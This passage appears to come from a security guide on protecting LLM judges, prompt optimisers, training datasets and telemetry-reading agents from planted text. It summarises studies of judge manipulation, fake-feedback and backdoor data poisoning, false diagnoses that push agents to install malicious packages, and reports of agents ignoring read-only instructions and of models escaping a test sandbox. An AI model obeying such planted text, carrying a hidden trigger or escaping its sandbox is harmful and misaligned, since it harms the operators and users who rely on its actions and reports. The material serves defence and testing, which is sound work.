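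Invented progress like this made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judge failed tasks as successful 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A customer may be able to persuade the assistant to say that a refund meets the rules, even though they can't rewrite its reasoning. The judge needs evidence to check that statement, but Langfuse's current evaluators read only one observation at a time, not the rest of the trace. If the team scores the top-level observation, the judge may see the customer's request and the final reply but not the order record that contradicts them.

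Commercial evaluators have similar weaknesses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that Alibaba's PAI platform was vulnerable. It also found that robustness varied substantially with the wording of the judge's prompt, so a team has to test its own prompt even if another team has tested the same model. Judges that compare several answers are also at risk. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, includes an attack that makes a judge select the attacker's answer.

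### From fake feedback to a changed prompt

Some teams use a model to improve their application's prompt. This optimiser reads requests, replies and scores, then writes a new prompt that should score better. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested whether users could mislead the optimiser by adding fake feedback to their requests.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 and requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The attacker added a high fake score to requests likely to produce a harmful reply and a low one to the others. The genuine score measured helpfulness and came from a separate model that the attacker couldn't influence. They then measured how often the application gave harmful replies to a separate set of requests.

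| Requests the optimiser saw | Harmful replies at the start | Highest rate during 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, without fake feedback | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful, with fake feedback | 7% | 30% |
| 10% harmful with fake feedback, the rest mostly harmless | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful, with fake feedback and tags around each request | 7% | 15% |

The last column reports the worst round, so it shows how bad the prompt could get if optimisation stopped there. One of the resulting prompts included an instruction to minimise refusals. A reviewer would probably notice that, but might miss a subtler change.

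When Zhao and colleagues used a score for correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful replies rose to 27% without fake feedback and to 56% with it. The helpfulness score apparently also rewarded safe behaviour, so optimising for it favoured continued refusal of harmful requests.

Some agents write their own standing instructions, called skills, from records of past work. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, added 20 poisoned tasks to the work that such agents learned from. The agents then wrote a hidden rule into their skills and followed it when a later task contained the attacker's trigger. The attack worked in 79.6% of cases on average with one model, Kimi-K2.5, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary tasks by only 1.1 percentage points.

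The attacker in these tests had more control than a typical chat user. They supplied the reference answer for each poisoned task and refined the wording on a copy of the system. Simpler attacks averaged 37.6% or less. A team that lets users submit corrections and automatically learns from them would give outsiders some of the same control.

### How much poisoned data a fine-tuned model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. A team therefore can't count on a large volume of clean conversations to dilute an attack.

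The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), much like a chat user, can only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce the desired statement, then uses the ratings to reinforce it. Hundreds of examples were enough for a measurable effect, even when mixed with honest feedback. The model later made the statements in response to ordinary prompts.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained neither German words nor the instruction to use German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples alone never answered in German.

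The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. With that much clean data, about 500 poisoned examples were enough for the model to start learning the behaviour.

The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German and mostly links it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the strength of the behaviour when the name appears:

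```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the name. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 0.03 on their own and about 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

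The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, but was weaker. On prompts that contained the trigger, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training only on examples of cheating on tasks, and 15.7% of the time when four-fifths of the examples were clean.

Conversations from a single shop tend to have similar tasks and formats, so an export could easily supply the matching clean data. The attacker would find it harder to create the poisoned data, because an instruction typed into the chat normally stays in the recorded conversation, where a reviewer can see it. An export that keeps only the last question and answer could remove the instruction but keep its effect on the reply. The language-model experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed, so they don't show how often this would happen with real traces.

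### Limiting what a false score can do

An evaluator should have no tools, so that a successful injection can only produce a wrong score or explanation. If a score depends on a fact, such as whether an order qualified for a refund, the team can check the order record with ordinary code. An assistant that summarises traces should not have permission to edit prompts or datasets. If the platform can't separate these permissions, engineers can use the assistant from a read-only account.

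The scoring guide belongs in the judge's system message, and the recorded text belongs in a user message between clear boundaries. The tags that Zhao and colleagues tested halved the highest rate of harmful replies. A customer who knows the tags can imitate them, so the application should add a new random string to them for each request. Boundaries don't help much against a false claim like the one in the refund example, just as a warning about untrusted data didn't reliably stop Canale's cover stories. Replacing customers' text with placeholders, which the next section covers, is rarely practical here because the judge needs to read the conversation.

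People should score a random sample of the conversations the judge scored, without seeing its results. Langfuse says agreement between strong judges and people is 80–90% on many measures of quality, but that figure doesn't measure how a judge handles planted text. LangChain suggests sending conversations with negative feedback to reviewers, which helps find faults but would miss a bad reply with a falsely high score. If 1% of conversations contain an attack, a random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none, so the team should also check some of the highest-scoring conversations. Reviewers shouldn't ask an assistant to summarise a conversation before they score it, because the planted text could mislead the assistant too.

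### Controlling what enters a dataset

Every example needs a provenance record, which states where it came from and how it was selected. For the shop, the record could contain:

- the trace's identifier and date, and a pseudonym for the customer;
- the rule that selected the conversation, with the score and the version of the evaluator;
- the reviewer's name and any changes to the text;
- the prompts, test sets and models that used the example.

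LangSmith's logs link a trace to the example made from it, but LangSmith keeps traces for only 14 or 400 days, and adding a trace to a dataset doesn't extend the shorter period by default. The team should therefore store the provenance record with the example.

Each customer's contribution should be capped by both a fixed number and a percentage. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, a 1% limit would allow one customer to supply 1,000, twice as many as Qwen3-8B needed to start learning the hidden behaviour. An attacker can open several accounts, so the cap should also apply to the combined contribution of accounts that share a payment method or send nearly identical messages. Agents that learn skills from their own work need a much lower limit, since 20 tasks were enough in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

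New conversations should go to a review queue and enter a dataset only after someone approves them. A single LangSmith rule shouldn't both queue a conversation and add it to the dataset, because it would add the conversation without waiting for the reviewer. For test sets, reviewers also have to check the expected answer. If they approve a false one, later versions will fail the test for behaving correctly.

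Reviewers should check groups of examples that share a customer, name or unusual phrase, as well as individual examples, because a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with any single number list. After training, the team can run the same questions with and without the shared feature and compare the answers. The team should also keep all of a customer's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so that an attacker can't influence both the model and the test meant to catch the change.

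## Protecting agents that read telemetry

A team can make a telemetry-reading agent safer by changing the text it reads or by limiting what it can do. AIOpsShield, which Pasquini and colleagues built to stop their own attack, changes the text. It blocked every attack in their tests, but it relies on the assumption that outsiders' text adds little to a diagnosis. That assumption is often wrong for a chatbot's traces, so protecting an agent that reads them has to depend more on limiting what it can do.

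### How AIOpsShield hides outsiders' text

AIOpsShield sits between the observability tools and the agent. Its setup starts from the tainted records that a canary run found. For free-text log lines, a language model writes a regular expression that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. For structured records such as JSON, ordinary code derives the layout and the model only names the fields. Both methods produce a template that labels each variable part, for example as "timestamp" or "username". AIOpsShield treats any part that held the canary as untrusted.

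Real attack text may contain characters that the canary didn't, so a pattern written around the canary could miss it. AIOpsShield therefore replaces the canary with five random strings of printable characters and asks the model for one pattern that matches all five versions. A program tests the pattern and reports any failure to the model, which tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still advise having a person check the patterns.

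Take an invented error line from the parcel shop. During setup, the log contains this:

```
09:14:22 WARN lookup_order failed: order "CANARY" not found (code 404)
```

The template keeps the fixed words and labels the rest:

```
{timestamp} WARN lookup_order failed: order "{order_number, untrusted}" not found (code {error_code})
```

Weeks later, an attacker gives the chatbot a false cause and a harmful repair in place of an order number. The lookup fails, and the application logs the text:

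```
17:40:05 WARN lookup_order failed: order "<false cause and repair>" not found (code 404)
```

The agent receives this version:

```
17:40:05 WARN lookup_order failed: order "order_number#16" not found (code 404)
```

AIOpsShield replaces some strings in the telemetry with placeholders, but only in the agent's copy, so engineers can read the original. The agent still sees the time, the failing tool and the error code. The same string always gets the same placeholder, even in later sessions, so the agent can tell that one value caused 300 errors without seeing the value.

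### What the tests covered

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks from their main experiment with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. However, the attacker didn't adapt the method to try to get around the filter.

To test whether masking made the agent less effective, they also ran it without any attack on 12 benchmark tasks, three times each. The agent, GPT-4.1 in the Flash design, succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is only limited evidence that masking does no harm. The tasks involve just two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database account, and neither depends on anything a customer typed. The agent also failed every run of five tasks both with and without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't show a drop in performance.

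The AIOpsShield filter has several gaps, including any field that the canary run missed. The filter has no template for such a field, so outsiders' text in it reaches the agent unmasked.

A template can also be faulty. If an attacker types a copy of the line's normal ending, a carelessly written pattern can stop there and leave the rest of the attacker's text visible. One of the researchers' published patterns avoids this by requiring the line to end right after the fixed words. But it doesn't allow a line break in the user name, so an entry with one would apparently match no template.

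AIOpsShield, as its paper describes it, masks a record only when it finds a match, so unmatched records reach the agent unmasked. A safer rule is to withhold any unmatched record from a source that outsiders can write to, and to tell the agent only when and where it occurred. The drawback is that if a new release rewords its error messages, the agent can't see those errors until the team repeats the setup. But the team will notice this problem, whereas an unmasked field can go unnoticed for months.

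AIOpsShield also does nothing about text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool.

### Why a conversation is harder to mask

Masking an AI trace is technically easy. The customer's message sits in a known attribute, so a filter can replace it without a regular expression, but the masked trace may be useless.

If the shop's assistant starts approving refunds that the rules don't allow, an agent that reads placeholders sees only that a customer sent `message#31`, the assistant answered with `reply#31`, no tool failed and the answer took two seconds. The cause could be a phrase that customers have learned to use, a misleading delivery note or an ambiguous sentence in the refund rules. The agent can't tell which without reading the conversation. Reading only the reply isn't safe either, because the assistant may have repeated the customer's words. Pasquini and colleagues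 note that many other uses of language models, such as answering questions about documents, need the untrusted text itself.

An agent can investigate many faults in AI applications, such as timeouts, rejected keys, failing tools and rising token counts, without seeing any message text. It makes sense to mask that text by default and decide separately how to handle faults in the answers themselves.

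In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) built a system that records changes in a service's state as short typed entries and stores free text, such as stack traces and request bodies, separately. The agent sees only a reference to the free text. If the agent requests the text, a gateway checks that nobody has altered it since it was recorded and delivers it between markers that label it as untrusted. The check doesn't detect text planted by an attacker, because the attacker wrote it before the system recorded it.

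None of 50 injection attempts succeeded against either version of the system, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Diagnosis also improved. On 120 deliberately caused faults, the same model's combined score for finding faults and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.867 with ordinary structured logs to 0.953. Some of that gain probably came from the gateway, which also prepares a map of the system's current state. The faults were problems such as crashes, memory leaks and network delays, so the result is weak evidence about diagnosing a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Adopting the design also requires replacing the software that produces the telemetry.

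For faults in the answers themselves, a model without tools can read each conversation and fill in a form with fixed choices. For the refund problem, the form might look like this:

```
topic: refund
assistant_agreed: yes
order_lookup_made: no
rule_cited: none
```

Ordinary code rejects any value that isn't on the list, and the diagnosing agent sees only the forms. It could learn from them that nearly all the wrong approvals skipped the order lookup. A planted sentence can still make the model choose a false value. Fixed outputs didn't stop false claims in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments. But if the model reads each conversation separately, the sentence can falsify only the form for that conversation, so an attacker would need many conversations to change the overall pattern.

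The form requires an extra model call per conversation, and it can't capture a cause that nobody thought to include. If the text has a predictable format, ordinary code can extract the fields without a model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested a team of agents that processed invoices from email. A planted note led the agents to change a supplier's bank details in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a small program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. With this change, no part of the note reached any agent in 40 runs.

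If neither approach works, the agent can list the conversations that matter and leave a person to read them. The viewer should show the original messages separately from the agent's report, because the attacker's sentences would look like the agent's findings if they replaced the placeholders in the report. This is the slowest option, but it suits rare and serious faults, and the person is likely to notice things that no form covers.

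### Separating reading from changing

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety with current kinds of language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

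The simplest way to apply this to telemetry is to give the diagnosing agent a read-only account. Changes are made through a separate account, whose credentials are kept out of the diagnosing agent's environment. Instructing the agent not to change anything is not enough, since one model in Shah's LogJack tests often violated that instruction. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, describes read-only assistants as suitable for moderate-risk settings. For agents that can make changes, it calls for minimal permissions, staged deployment and independent verification.

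A team has to check what "read-only" access allows in practice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that `find`, a standard command for locating files, can also execute code on the files it finds. They suggest replacing such commands with purpose-built tools that can only search. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to read passwords or keys, because the agent could repeat them in its report.

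Splitting the work between agents need not make them less effective. *AOI* (2026) describes a system in which a read-only agent diagnoses cloud faults and another agent repairs them. The repair agent's changes have to pass a gate. The paper reports that this separation improved performance.

But two accounts don't help much if the diagnosing agent can pass free text to the repairing agent. Alhindi shows this with the Rule of Two, a guideline from Meta that allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading text from outsiders, seeing private data, and making changes or sending data out. Every agent in the invoice team satisfied the rule, but the team as a whole did not, because the agents passed text to each other. The planted note reached the coordinating agent, which could change bank details, in 23 of 40 runs.

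A team can find such routes by drawing an arrow wherever one agent can write something that another reads, including shared tickets, notes and logs. If untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can make changes, the team has to cut a route or remove a permission. For the shop, the diagnosing agent should pass on a fault code and a service name instead of a paragraph.

### Limiting permissions to the task

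Alhindi also measured how well narrow permissions protect an agent. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads while it does office tasks. An agent based on gpt-4o-mini ran on seL4, a small operating system kernel that checks every call to a tool. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed.

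Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks it could still be real. The model sometimes tried to call a function it didn't need, and the kernel blocked the call.

All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task needed, and about half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. A repair agent that is allowed to install packages has the same problem, because that permission also covers malicious ones.

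The 7% is also a best case, since Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. During an incident, a team doesn't know in advance which repair it will need, so it will tend to grant more permissions.

### Design patterns and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has little or no control over its actions. The table shows how they apply to telemetry.

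| Pattern | How it would work | What planted text can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an engineer's request into a predefined action and never sees the result | Nothing, unless the engineer pastes it into the request | The agent can't investigate |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before it reads any logs | Change the content of a step, such as the text of a report | The best next step often depends on the last result |
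| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each record separately and returns a fixed value | Falsify the value for its own record | One model call per record |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles placeholders, and a model without tools reads the text behind them | Falsify the text behind a placeholder | More software to build, and the planning model can't reason about the text |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a program that processes the logs | Alter the data that the program passes on | The agent can't react to an unexpected finding |
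| Context minimisation | Software removes the text once the agent has turned it into a query | Influence that query | Later steps lose any detail the query left out |

The plan-then-execute pattern is a poor fit for diagnosis. An engineer who finds dropped network packets looks somewhere different from one who finds a full disk, and an agent with a fixed plan can't adapt in this way. Map-reduce and dual LLM suit diagnosis better because the agent can keep investigating while another model handles the dangerous text. The action selector works well for repair, where the agent should have few choices anyway. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough for every use.

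Some newer systems track where each value came from. Alhindi describes one, CaMeL, in which a policy can block a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. A similar policy for repairs could block any command whose package address or version number came from a log entry. This would address AIOpsDoom's false repairs directly, because the attacker has to supply the package source in the planted text.

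Tracking also has a drawback. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that if software summarises many earlier steps together, one untrusted entry can make the whole summary untrusted. The policy would then block legitimate repairs as well. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

### Checking proposed commands

The framework an agent runs on may not check the values the agent passes to its tools. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, which all controlled which tools an agent could call but didn't check the values in each call by default. A team using one of these frameworks has to add that check itself.

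Shah, who ran the LogJack tests, recommends sorting proposed actions by risk. Software would approve reads automatically, block shell commands and changes to access rights, and hold other changes for a person to review. This policy doesn't depend on anyone noticing the planted text. Shah did not test it, and a checker that recognises dangerous commands by their wording can miss the same command written differently.

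A closed list of actions is stricter because the agent never writes a command. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for security alerts. The model chooses among six kinds of action, such as blocking an internet address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and supplies only the target. Other software checks that the target has the right format, inserts it into a prepared command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters.

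In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, 36 of which would have blocked the right address. One proposal to stop a process had a target in the wrong format, which the checker would have rejected. In the other four cases, the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. Koutidis and colleagues count these four errors as contained because blocking an address was on the list of allowed actions, but on a real network it could have cut off legitimate users while the intruder's account stayed open. A closed list limits the harm a mistake can do but doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right action. None of the actions ran, because all of them required a person's approval.

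For the shop, the list could allow only two actions, restarting one of the named services and returning to the previous release. An agent limited to these can't carry out any of the three harmful repairs from the AIOpsDoom experiments. An attacker might still cause needless restarts, so the software should also limit how often each action can run.

The drawback is that the agent can't carry out most repairs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patches and configuration changes need a longer list or a person's approval. They also put a model-based filter in front of their agent, which raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That delay is tolerable when a person has to approve the action anyway, but not when a user is waiting for the decision. The filter detected 94.5% of the 200 attack texts in their test, but these came from collections of harmful requests, so the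 rate may not hold for plausible false diagnoses.

### Network access and sandboxes

A diagnosing agent usually needs to reach only the monitoring platform and its model provider. The team can enforce this limit with the same kind of outbound allowlist that controls where traces go. If the agent can't reach the attacker's server, a planted command can't download a package from it or send stolen keys to it.

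An agent that makes repairs is harder to confine because real repairs often require downloads. It can use an internal store of packages the team has approved, but that store needs as much protection as the agent. Alhindi writes that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a flaw in a package proxy, which was the environment's only exit.

An agent's commands should run in an isolated sandbox with no production credentials. A small verified kernel such as seL4 offers a stronger barrier than an ordinary container, but most agent software can't run on it directly. Alhindi's prototype ran in an emulator, in a configuration that the kernel's proofs don't cover.

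A sandbox is also useful for testing a repair before it reaches the live system, but a repair that seems to work may still be malicious. In the AIOpsDoom attack, the attacker caused the errors and could stop sending bad requests once the agent had installed the package. The errors would then disappear as if the package had fixed them.

### When the false repair also convinces the engineer

Human approval can fail because a repair plausible enough to fool the agent may also fool the engineer. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the accurate details their agent added to the false diagnosis would help the diagnosis get past human review, but they didn't test this on people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests can annoy people so much that they stop reading them.

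The objection is sound if the engineer sees only the agent's explanation and an "approve" button. The engineer then has to judge the attacker's story from a retelling of it. Approval is more useful if the request shows evidence the attacker couldn't write:

- the exact command, and the record from which each address, package name and version number came;
- whether outsiders can write to that record;
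- at least one measurement or log entry from a source closed to outsiders that supports the claimed cause.

AIOpsDoom's main example would probably fail such a review. In the planted text, the attacker blamed "page not found" errors on the web server's encryption settings. A server can return that error only after receiving the request, and an encryption mismatch would normally stop the connection before then. The review would also show that the package source in the command came from a field that anyone on the internet can fill in.

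Even a careful engineer will sometimes approve a bad change at three in the morning. Some changes should therefore be impossible to approve during an incident, such as adding a package source, installing an older version with known flaws or turning off encryption. They can go through the team's normal change process, where someone else reviews them without the pressure of an incident. This will occasionally delay a genuine repair, but returning to the previous release is often a good enough stopgap.

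Software should ask for approval rarely enough that people still read the requests, so it makes sense to allow read operations automatically. It must also ensure that each approval permits only one action. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, an action approved once can run several times. The software can prevent this by counting the uses of each approval outside the agent's prompt, in a store the agent can't change.

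### Minimum controls for each job

These are the minimum controls for agents that read text from outsiders. An agent that does two of these jobs needs the controls for both, and it is usually better to split it into two agents.

| Agent's job | What it reads | What it can do | Network and accounts | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Original text, if the summary needs it | Return plain text without active links or images; no tools | Model provider only; no account that can change anything | Opens the original records before closing an alert or acting on the summary |
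| Diagnose | Placeholders by default; fixed fields for faults in the answers | Run read-only queries with purpose-built tools | Monitoring platform and model provider; read-only account without access to secrets | Checks the cause against records that outsiders can't write to |
| Repair | A fault code and other fixed fields from the diagnosis; no free text from outsiders | Choose from a closed list, with checked targets and a limit on repeats | Approved package store and the affected service; a separate account for those actions only | Approves every change except easily reversible ones such as a single restart |

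The controls on an agent that summarises telemetry do not ensure that its summaries are true, even though summarising seems the safest task. An attacker can still plant a claim that hides an intrusion, so the person reading the summary has to check the original records.

The shop's current agent breaks the table's rules because it can restart services and roll back releases, and it also reads error messages that customers can write. The shop could keep the agent for diagnosis, mask its input and remove its ability to take either action. A small program would then receive a service name and one of the two permitted actions. It would restart the service without approval (at most once an hour, say) but hold a rollback until an engineer approved it.

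The repair row fits coding agents less well, because nobody can list every possible code change in advance. An agent that fixes reported errors can work in a disposable sandbox without the developer's credentials and submit its changes for review. The reviewer should look closely at new dependencies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can add a malicious package to the code without downloading it, then wait for the developer to install it when the build fails.

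## Testing the defences and responding to poisoned telemetry

An upgrade can stop a defence from working without producing an error message. A team can check for this with an acceptance test, which is a fixed set of harmless inputs with a pass condition for each stage that recorded text goes through.

### An acceptance test for the whole installation

The team needs a test copy of the installation and a small web server of its own that records every request. If a request arrives during the test, some component has followed a planted address. Each input should contain its own canary.

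| Stage | Harmless input | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | One trace without a key and one with a revoked key | The endpoint refuses both |
| Parsing | A forbidden attribute key that tries to set an optional label for all traces, then an ordinary trace without that label | The platform rejects the key, and the second trace has no label |
| Routing | Trace headers that name the team's server as an extra destination | The server receives nothing, and the trace arrives only in the usual project |
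| Display | A message with a bold tag, a remote image and a terminal colour code | Every viewer, alert email and assistant shows them as text, and nothing requests the image |
| Agent | An error with a believable false cause that recommends restarting a dummy service | The agent makes no tool call to restart the service or change anything else |
| Evaluator | The same bad reply with and without a false claim of approval | The scores differ no more than repeated scores of one reply do |
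| Training data | A test conversation with a high score | It waits in the review queue and enters no dataset |

The parsing test needs a second trace because the endpoint can report success before the worker reads the key. If the test fails, the worker may stay corrupted until someone restarts it, so the test should never run on the live platform.

The agent test is the easiest to misread, because the agent will pass without having seen the planted text if a filter removes it or the log cuts it short. The team should check the agent's recorded prompt for the canary. It should also run the test once with the filter off, to find out whether the limits on the agent's permissions hold by themselves. A third version should use the same error with no planted text, to show what the agent does without it, since some models in Shah's LogJack tests issued dangerous commands even on harmless logs.

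Testers have to use the recorded tool calls to judge whether an attack succeeded, because the agent's final answer may hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer gave no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models.

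### When to repeat the test

The whole test should run before launch, and the relevant parts after each change:

- a new model: the agent and evaluator tests;
- a new tool: the agent test, with texts that recommend using that tool;
- a new log format: the display and agent tests, plus a new canary run, because masking templates may no longer match;
- a platform upgrade: everything except the agent test, and that too if the platform supplies the agent or its MCP server.

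A newer model may not be safer in every respect. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But in a general audit of its behaviour, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. That audit didn't involve logs, but a planted log entry may contain a false approval.

### Reading a result of zero

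Suppose the agent passes every trial. The team still doesn't know that the true success rate is zero, only that it is probably low. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the rate p at which n trials would all fail with a probability of just 2.5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.025,   so   p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)
```

Shah reports 0 of 160 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a p of about 2.3%. If that were the true rate, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − 0.023)^100, or about 90%. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of trials.

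| Trials with no success | Upper end of the 95% interval | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 72 | 5.0% | 99% |
| 160 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 367 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 31% |

An attacker who can plant text through a web form can easily make 100 attempts, so 20 trials without a successful attack are weak evidence that the defences work. For an agent that can change production systems, several hundred trials are reasonable, and they are practical because software can run them.

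The calculation assumes independent trials, but Shah's 160 trials used 32 texts, each run five times. If all five runs of a text gave the same result, the test would amount to 32 trials, and the upper end would be 10.9%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two figures, and testing new texts would reduce it more than repeating the same ones.

Dependence between attempts also affects the attacker. If half of all planted texts always worked and the other half never did, a single attempt would succeed 50% of the time, and repeating the same text 100 times wouldn't improve the odds. Real results show a milder form of this dependence. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have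 been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The 90% in the example above is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps resending similar text.

An attack success rate measured with existing attacks may be far too low for an attacker who learns from failures. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that red teamers developed against this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

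A defence that blocks every attack in a fixed test can still let adaptive attacks through. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to 0.0% on every model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) lists PIGuard among several defences that did well against fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. On one small model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt.

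Checks outside the model seem to hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from other models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result supports placing checks outside the model, but it is weaker evidence of how well one would work on an agent's commands, because recognising a harmful repair is much harder than recognising a known secret.

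A zero success rate in testing also applies only to the setup tested. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

A team therefore needs two kinds of test. A fixed set of texts shows whether a change has made the agent worse. Before launch and after major changes, a person or an attacking model should also spend a set number of rounds rewriting the attacks that failed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks developed against weaker models were not particularly likely to work on robust ones. Attacks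 that have beaten strong models are a good starting point.

### Signs of an attack

None of these signs proves an attack, and each has common harmless causes.

| Sign | Where to look | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an error field that reads like an instruction or a repair | Exception messages, URL paths, User-Agent headers | Developers often put advice in error messages |
| A sender the team doesn't recognise | Source addresses and service names for each ingestion key | A new server or a contractor's laptop |
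| Unusual attribute keys | Keys that appear for the first time, especially long ones or ones with reserved names | A library update |
| A new export address | Configuration changes and connections that the firewall blocked | A planned migration |
| A tool call soon after the agent read a log | The agent's own trace | Normal work for a diagnosing agent |

The tool-call sign is too common to be useful by itself. A narrower search would flag only calls whose arguments contain an address, package name or version number that the agent read earlier in the session, in a field that outsiders can write to. This would catch a command copied from that field but miss a harmful repair that the agent devised itself after reading a false diagnosis.

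To run that search, the team needs records that connect what the agent read to what it did, and ordinary traces often lack them. Shah and Kathrotia injected faults into 120 simulated agent runs and tried to find the step that caused each failure. Standard OpenTelemetry spans led them to the right step in 10.8% of runs. Their own records, which give each piece of text an identifier, a source label and a hash of its content, did so in 98.3%. When they removed the identifiers and labels that link one step to the next, the success rate fell to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so other systems would probably see a smaller gain. Each record takes up only about 524 bytes, though, so trying the method requires little storage.

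*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. It also recommends preventing agents from writing to logs, since an agent that can edit its own records can remove evidence of what it did. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends logging changes to plugins.

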